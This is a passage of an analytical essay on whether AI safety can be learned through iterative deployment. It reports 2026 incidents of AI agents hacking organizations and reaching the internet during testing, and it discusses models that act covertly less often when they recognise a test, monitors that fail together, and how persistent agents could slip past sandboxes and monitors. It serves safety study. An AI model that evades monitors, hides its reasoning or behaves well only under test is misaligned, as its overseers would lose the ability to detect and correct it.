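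OpenAI responded by moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to Brockman, who is quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The company also began a broad review of its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

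The review helped OpenAI find failures, but it also showed how much the company had missed. OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 that its AI had accessed a Medicare portal in June. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other companies. Anthropic did not discover that its Claude models had hacked three organizations until it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

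| Case | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | Users complained; rollback began on 28 April |
| Gemini's intrusions | May 2026 | Google disclosed them on 18 September |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI announced its AI's role about a week later |

Developers can learn from failures only if they can trace them, and this is harder with agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, than it was with chatbots. Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was happening to them. When an agent acts on someone else's computer, the person who set the task may see only the finished work, and the computer's owner may see an intruder without knowing where it came from. After unidentified agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the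 research group Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

Several of these incidents happened before any release. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model under test, and the intrusions by Claude and Gemini also took place during testing. Capable agents can reach the outside world during training and testing, but in the usual version of the argument this first happens at deployment, so developers can control the risk by releasing a system gradually. With such agents, developers have to treat the first test as a deployment and limit it accordingly.

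So far, the incidents also partly support the claim that failures appear while they are still small enough to tolerate. Nobody has reported a catastrophe, and companies that had underestimated the danger changed their practices. But luck as well as planning limited the damage, because the companies had not chosen these targets or arranged a trial with them.

### Whether developers can stop

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after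 the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI concluded that its exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

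OpenAI had also halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a finished product because of its own findings. SDIO did worse in 1990, when it dropped its integrated tests but kept the date of the deployment decision. Still, OpenAI resumed training its strongest models within days of halting the release, so it can withhold one model from the public while developing others.

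Anthropic has announced a longer delay. In September its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The argument concerns the speed of feedback, since lessons that arrive after the next model is finished cannot shape it.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's plans in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company moved the start of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. The company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances its capabilities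 to help build a stronger one. Amodei proposed that the whole industry initially wait 60 to 90 days before using new models this way.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The decision therefore differed in kind from OpenAI's September pause. A company that stops only after an accident is relying on the first accident being small. Amodei nevertheless rejected a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

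Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. The company's stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the decision was not new. The blogger accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But only Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to proceed.

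Competition makes it harder for a developer to stop. OpenAI cited the drawbacks of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind. The proposal is sensible, but it is also an admission that a developer acting alone is under pressure to keep its pauses short.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organizations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

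One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would detect it. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how such removals affect its conclusions.

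### Models that recognize a test

Robert Jarrell defended SDI by arguing that a program cannot tell simulated input from real input. He was right about missile defense software, but developers can't assume the same of a modern language model, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how people test AI.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it were given a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. These models are more than a year old,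 and their successors are much more capable.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested than if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

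Test results can be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, recognizes 80 percent of tests, and never misbehaves in the tests it recognizes. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent. If a newer model recognizes 98 percent of tests and is otherwise the same, they will measure 0.2 percent and may believe they have reduced the problem tenfold.

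Evaluation awareness weakens the case for relying on tests, and to that extent it strengthens the case for learning from use. Use shows how a model behaves on real tasks, however well it can recognize tests. Developers can also turn records of use into more realistic tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Both approaches depend on monitoring, because someone has to notice what the model does outside tests.

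Researchers can currently monitor models by reading much of the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Brockman warned in November that this monitoring could become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Developers could then lose one of their best ways of telling whether a model behaves well for the right reasons.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

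Iteration works by trial and error, so it cannot correct an error that removes the chance of another trial. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), arguing that people must succeed on the first critical try at aligning a system powerful enough to kill everyone. He thought experience with weaker systems would not be enough, because methods that work on a system that can't defeat its makers may fail on one that can. OpenAI's account of persistence describes a mild version of this problem, in which restrictions that had stopped weaker models did not stop a stronger one.

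A record of past success is weak evidence that the next model will be safe. Suppose every new model carried the same unknown risk of causing a catastrophe, and ten in a row had caused none. At 95 percent confidence, this would rule out only a risk above about 26 percent per model, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 5 percent. A billion safe conversations with those models would not lower that limit much if the danger came from a flaw shared by every copy of a model and triggered by a situation that had not yet arisen. Later models also do not carry the same risk as earlier ones, because they can do more.

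Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people would have to get the critical attempt right the first time but argued that they could learn useful things beforehand. Researchers can study deception or disobedience in weaker systems, try out remedies and see which ones fail. This is a good reply to the claim that iteration is worthless, but it doesn't show that the lessons will be sufficient. Developers have better grounds for expecting old remedies to work on a slightly stronger model than on a much stronger one.

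Another reply, based on OpenAI's theory of continuous progress, is that there may be no single critical system, only a long series of systems, each a little more capable than the last. But a gradual increase in capability can produce an abrupt change in outcomes. A model that gets slightly better at escaping confinement may go from failing every time to succeeding once, and one success may be enough. Parnas saw the same difficulty in digital systems, where a small change in input can cause a large change in output.

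Mowshowitz raised a related doubt in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei had written that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the practical problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but rejected the idea that careful operation and moderate caution would be enough for much more capable systems. There is no evidence from use to settle this disagreement, because those systems do not exist yet.

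The proposals of November 2026 partly accept the objection. OpenAI conceded that a system designed to follow human intentions could still be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Both companies want developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing certain thresholds. Releasing the stronger model to the public cannot provide that evidence in advance, so developers would have to get it from tests, closely limited trials and experience with weaker systems, and then justify applying those results to the new model.

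## Engineering-based confidence in AI: layers, diversity and safety cases

Engineers in other fields have often had to trust designs that went beyond anything already in use, and they developed methods for deciding when to do so. Some AI researchers expect ordinary engineering to make AI safe in the same way. Whether they are right depends on how closely AI resembles the older technologies and whether backup safeguards, independent checks and written safety arguments work as well for it.

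### The comparison with jet engines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the best-known version of the argument in 2023, after Hinton had left Google and warned about AI. LeCun said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one, TechSpot reported. In a longer version of his remarks, printed by 21st Century Chronicle, he added that turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him calling the method "a process of iterative refinement". He accepted that mistakes might hurt some people, as they had with cars and airplanes.

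This is a sound answer to anyone who demands a complete safety plan for a machine that doesn't exist yet. But refinement worked for jet engines under favorable conditions. Manufacturers can run an engine on a test stand until it breaks. Much of an engine's behavior varies continuously with its operating conditions, so engineers can use a test at one temperature to infer how it will behave at nearby temperatures. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. One failure also usually damages only one aircraft and whatever it hits.

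Even jet engines can fail together. If each of an aircraft's four engines failed independently on one flight in 10,000, all four would fail on one flight in 10 quadrillion. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java, and all four engines stopped. The crew restarted engines after leaving the cloud and landed safely.

LeCun's optimism doesn't extend to the AI that companies now sell. According to the forum post, he agrees with many safety researchers that today's language models are uncontrollable, but disagrees about whether they are powerful enough to be a threat. He left Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to the introduction to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). In a conference session summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that human-level AI might arrive within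 five to ten years, probably through a different design. He said such systems would pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, making them "safe by construction".

The Eastport panel reasoned in much the same way when it rejected the existing missile defense designs and expressed confidence in one that nobody had drawn up. LeCun may be right about his design, but that is no reason to trust systems built on language models.

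David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, also compares AI with older technologies but draws a different lesson. He wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thinks that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act on their own, and he wants AI laboratories to have redundant safeguards like those of nuclear power plants and busy airports. Nuclear engineers have to analyze possible accidents before they start a reactor, because a meltdown would do too much harm for them to wait and learn from one. So comparisons with older technologies don't settle whether developers should improve AI while people use it or hold it back until they have better evidence.

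### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant.

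Their argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and people must change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked inputs. One major reason was safety, because testers struggle to anticipate all the conditions a complex model will meet.

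A sepsis-prediction tool sold by the hospital software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat. This failure supports caution about complex models, but it also shows that slow adoption is not a complete safeguard, since hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness became apparent.

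The two authors consider self-driving cars a better example. A game-playing program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, but cars needed more than two decades of a similar process because developers could not safely expand each round of testing very far beyond the last.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is useful either way. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Narayanan summarized the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", and wrote of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

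Like the Eastport panel's decentralized design, resilience is attractive because planners don't have to predict which part will fail. It is much less useful against a failure that spreads faster than people can respond or leaves too little intact to recover with.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, the blogger oliviahelens conceded that the two authors were probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. But she denied that gradual effects would show AI to be like earlier technologies. In the LessWrong version, she called that inference a non sequitur, because the effects may be gradual only "at first". She is right that slow adoption alone doesn't support the conclusion. It gives engineers time to find and correct faults, but doesn't show that they will succeed.

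Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is a weaker basis for trusting AI, because they described it as the median outcome and said they could not be certain of it. A median forecast may be a reasonable guide to economic policy, but safety engineers have to prepare for outcomes much worse than the median.

The essay also assumes that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and therefore that the speed of research matters less. The intrusions of 2026 are evidence against this, because several happened while companies were still testing their models. Slow adoption by hospitals, for example, would not have prevented an attack launched from a developer's own computers.

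Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have kept their general position on policy. Their later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

### Why a network has no battle groups

The Eastport panel wanted engineers to be able to work on each of its battle groups separately, as they can with aircraft parts. An aircraft engineer can specify what a turbine blade must withstand, test blades on their own and replace a bad one without redesigning the fuel pump.

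Developers of a neural network choose its general structure and its training data, then run a program that repeatedly measures the network's errors and adjusts its parameters, often billions of them, to reduce those errors. This process does not produce parts that each have a specification. One behavior can depend on parameters throughout the network, and a single parameter can affect many behaviors.

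Testers therefore have no obvious equivalent of a battle group to test alone. Repairs are also less contained, because further training to improve one of a network's behaviors can change others, as seems to have happened with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

Interpretability researchers try to find separate mechanisms inside a network after training. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire, an interpretability specialist and one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If researchers could reliably find the mechanism behind deception, they would recover part of the panel's advantage. They would still have to show that no other part of the network could also produce deception.

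Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of simple statistical models in use suggest that developers could also follow the panel's advice by avoiding complex models where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of the most advanced AI have chosen complex models because they are more capable. They can still put separable parts around the network, such as programs that restrict its access to other computers or monitor what it does.

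### Layers that fail together

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection that the company relies on: training a model to behave as intended, monitoring it, applying system-level controls and keeping it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach. During training, when the model's behavior is less certain, OpenAI depends more on the sandbox and monitoring. Within the sandbox, one barrier limits the model's privileges, another isolates its work from the underlying computer, and a third cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

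OpenAI says that if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. This helps less if the layers tend to fail on the same occasions. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and fail independently, 1 percent of those actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If they always miss the same actions, 10 percent get past both, the same as with one safeguard.

Safeguards can fail together even if different people build them and neither affects the other. It is enough that some actions are harder to catch than others. In this hypothetical example, each safeguard still misses 10 percent overall:

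| Type of action | Share of dangerous actions | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

For each type of action the two safeguards fail independently, yet together they miss nearly seven times as many actions as multiplying their average miss rates predicts. In general, if d is the chance that each safeguard misses a given action, the share that both miss is the average of d², which equals the variance of d plus the square of its average. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published this explanation for programs written by separate teams in December 1985, the same month the Eastport panel reported.

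An adversary makes matters worse by looking for the unfamiliar cases. If an AI agent used only the unfamiliar actions in the table, both safeguards would miss 67 percent of them.

A persistent agent can also make many attempts. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of attempts and a sandbox independently blocks 90 percent, so each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 percent. If developers stop the agent the first time the monitor catches it, its chance of ever escaping unnoticed falls to about 1.1 percent, because it will rarely get many attempts. But if the agent finds a kind of action that the monitor always misses, it can keep trying without being stopped.

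Developers can make their layers more independent by building them to work in different ways. Missile defense drew some of its evidence from different physical effects, such as the heat of a rocket engine and the drag of the atmosphere, so a decoy that fooled one sensor might not fool another. A sandbox has a similar advantage over a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because it can block a connection regardless of that reasoning.

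The training guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 include a rule that protects this kind of independence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalized the model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Training would then have disabled the monitor that relies on reading such plans. Keeping the reasoning out of the grading gives the monitor a better chance of catching misbehavior that training did not remove.

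Some layers are harder to make independent. In October 2025 OpenAI described safety as five layers, from a model's values to the security of the wider system (recorded in the forum post *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*). A model with the wrong values might deliberately try to defeat the outer layers, so a failure in the innermost layer could make several others more likely to fail.

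### Models that check other models

People can't review everything that AI agents do, so developers use other AI models to monitor and grade them. This practice depends on the checker making different mistakes from the model it checks. The Eastport panel similarly hoped that different vendors' programs would have different faults, but Knight and Leveson's experiment in the 1980s showed that programmers working separately tend to make some of the same mistakes.

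Different language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

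Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying a checker from another vendor may therefore provide less protection as models improve.

A checker catches fewer of a model's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 20 percent of four-option questions incorrectly, and the checker raises an alarm only when their answers differ. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent, so the checker misses about 7 percent of the model's errors. If instead both are wrong on 10 percent of questions and agree on 60 percent of those, they give the same wrong answer on 6 percent, and the checker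 misses 30 percent of the model's errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a better measure of similarity. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of questions. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible difference. In a simplified version that counts only right and wrong answers, observed agreement of 91 percent gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means no more similarity than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how much probability they assign to them.

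Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in ability. They also found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar.

Both studies relied mainly on questions with known answers, so their figures don't apply directly to a monitor watching an agent at work. Still, the results of the 2026 study of AI-written programs by Nogueira and colleagues are consistent with theirs.

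A developer could use an older, weaker model as the monitor, since its mistakes would probably differ more from the newest model's. But it might not understand what the newer model was doing. Checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment, such as a network barrier or a mathematical proof, avoid this problem, although they cover fewer kinds of misbehavior.

### AI that repairs AI

An experiment with Anthropic's Claude gives some support to Major Worden's 1985 hope that AI would debug software. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct 10 kinds of bad behavior in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it less capable.

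Claude found methods that worked for all 10 failures, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also improved results on safety tests that the researchers had withheld, which makes it less likely that Claude had merely taught the models to pass particular tests. Results also improved on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with hostile users. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the "safety gap", the difference between a model's starting score and the target score, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

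The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practiced on. This is direct evidence for a premise of iterative deployment, that repairs to one system can carry over to a stronger one. But the step is modest, because a model several times larger may have much the same abilities, while a new generation may have abilities that the repair was never tested against.

Chen and colleagues also chose to start with failures that public tests can measure because, they wrote, progress in alignment is otherwise hard to measure. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can reduce problems researchers already know how to detect. It provides much less evidence about a model that recognizes a test and behaves well only until the test ends.

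Using AI both to repair models and to judge the results also carries some risk, because a bad repair could look like a good one if the AI researcher and the AI judge have the same blind spot. Outside checks by people or by quite different methods would make the results more convincing. Even so, this is measured progress of a kind that SDIO's defenders could not offer in 1985.

### How a safety case works

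People need an argument to get from a test result to a decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI and proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

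The developer starts with a claim precise enough to be wrong, such as "this training run will not damage any computer outside the company". The developer then divides it into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. A reviewer tries to break the argument. In a much simplified, hypothetical case, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Other strong models tried to escape and failed | The model may become stronger than those models during training |
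| Monitors will notice an attempt | They caught 98% of planted attempts | The planted attempts all resembled past incidents |
| Staff will stop the run in time | They responded within minutes in drills | The model could do serious damage in seconds |

These are objections to the inference from the evidence to the claim, not to the evidence itself, and Parnas had objected to the same step in the case for SDI. A reviewer can also look for a weakness that several claims share. For example, if the models that tried to escape and the monitors belong to the same family, they may all overlook the same escape route.

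A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identified four arguments a developer might use to show that an AI system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, strong control measures would prevent it from causing one, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or, for much more powerful AI, credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. These arguments become harder to support as models improve. For example, a simple test can show that a weak model can't break into a bank, but it is much harder to show that a capable model will never choose to.

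### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for its own safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. The Eastport panel had made a similar concession about larger software systems.

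The guidelines cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. Developers would use both people and AI agents to check training data. They would set limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested, and block further progress if it exceeds them. They would also let partly trained models attack the sandbox to find gaps, under a separate safety analysis. They would keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident.

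Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* also describes rules for staff. Someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. A newly discovered problem that might invalidate the case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

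These are good rules for an organization under pressure to proceed, as SDIO was in 1990. But the people with vetoes work for the company whose product they would delay. Under the guidelines, auditors report to internal bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer needs a separate argument before it lets employees or customers use the model.

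In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that carrying out the whole list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about the habit of listing risks one by one, which is a fair objection because a list can only include dangers that somebody has thought of. He wanted OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give reviewers better evidence, because a model that tries to escape 50 times and fails is less safe than one that never tries.

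By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on what monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each new capability threshold, A News reported. Agreed standards would help reviewers because a developer could not decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

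The outside assessors now working at OpenAI will give these arguments a more independent test. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's secret efforts to work against its developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

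The four claims support one another less than their number might suggest, because some of the evidence for the others depends on the last one. If the last claim is false, a model could attempt subversion during internal use without leaving a recognizable trace in its reasoning, so the lack of recorded attempts would be weak evidence for the third claim. Good test results would also be harder to interpret, because assessors could not tell from the reasoning whether the model had behaved well only because it recognized the test. Evidence for the first claim depends less on what the model writes, because Apollo can get some of it by studying the training data and rewards directly.
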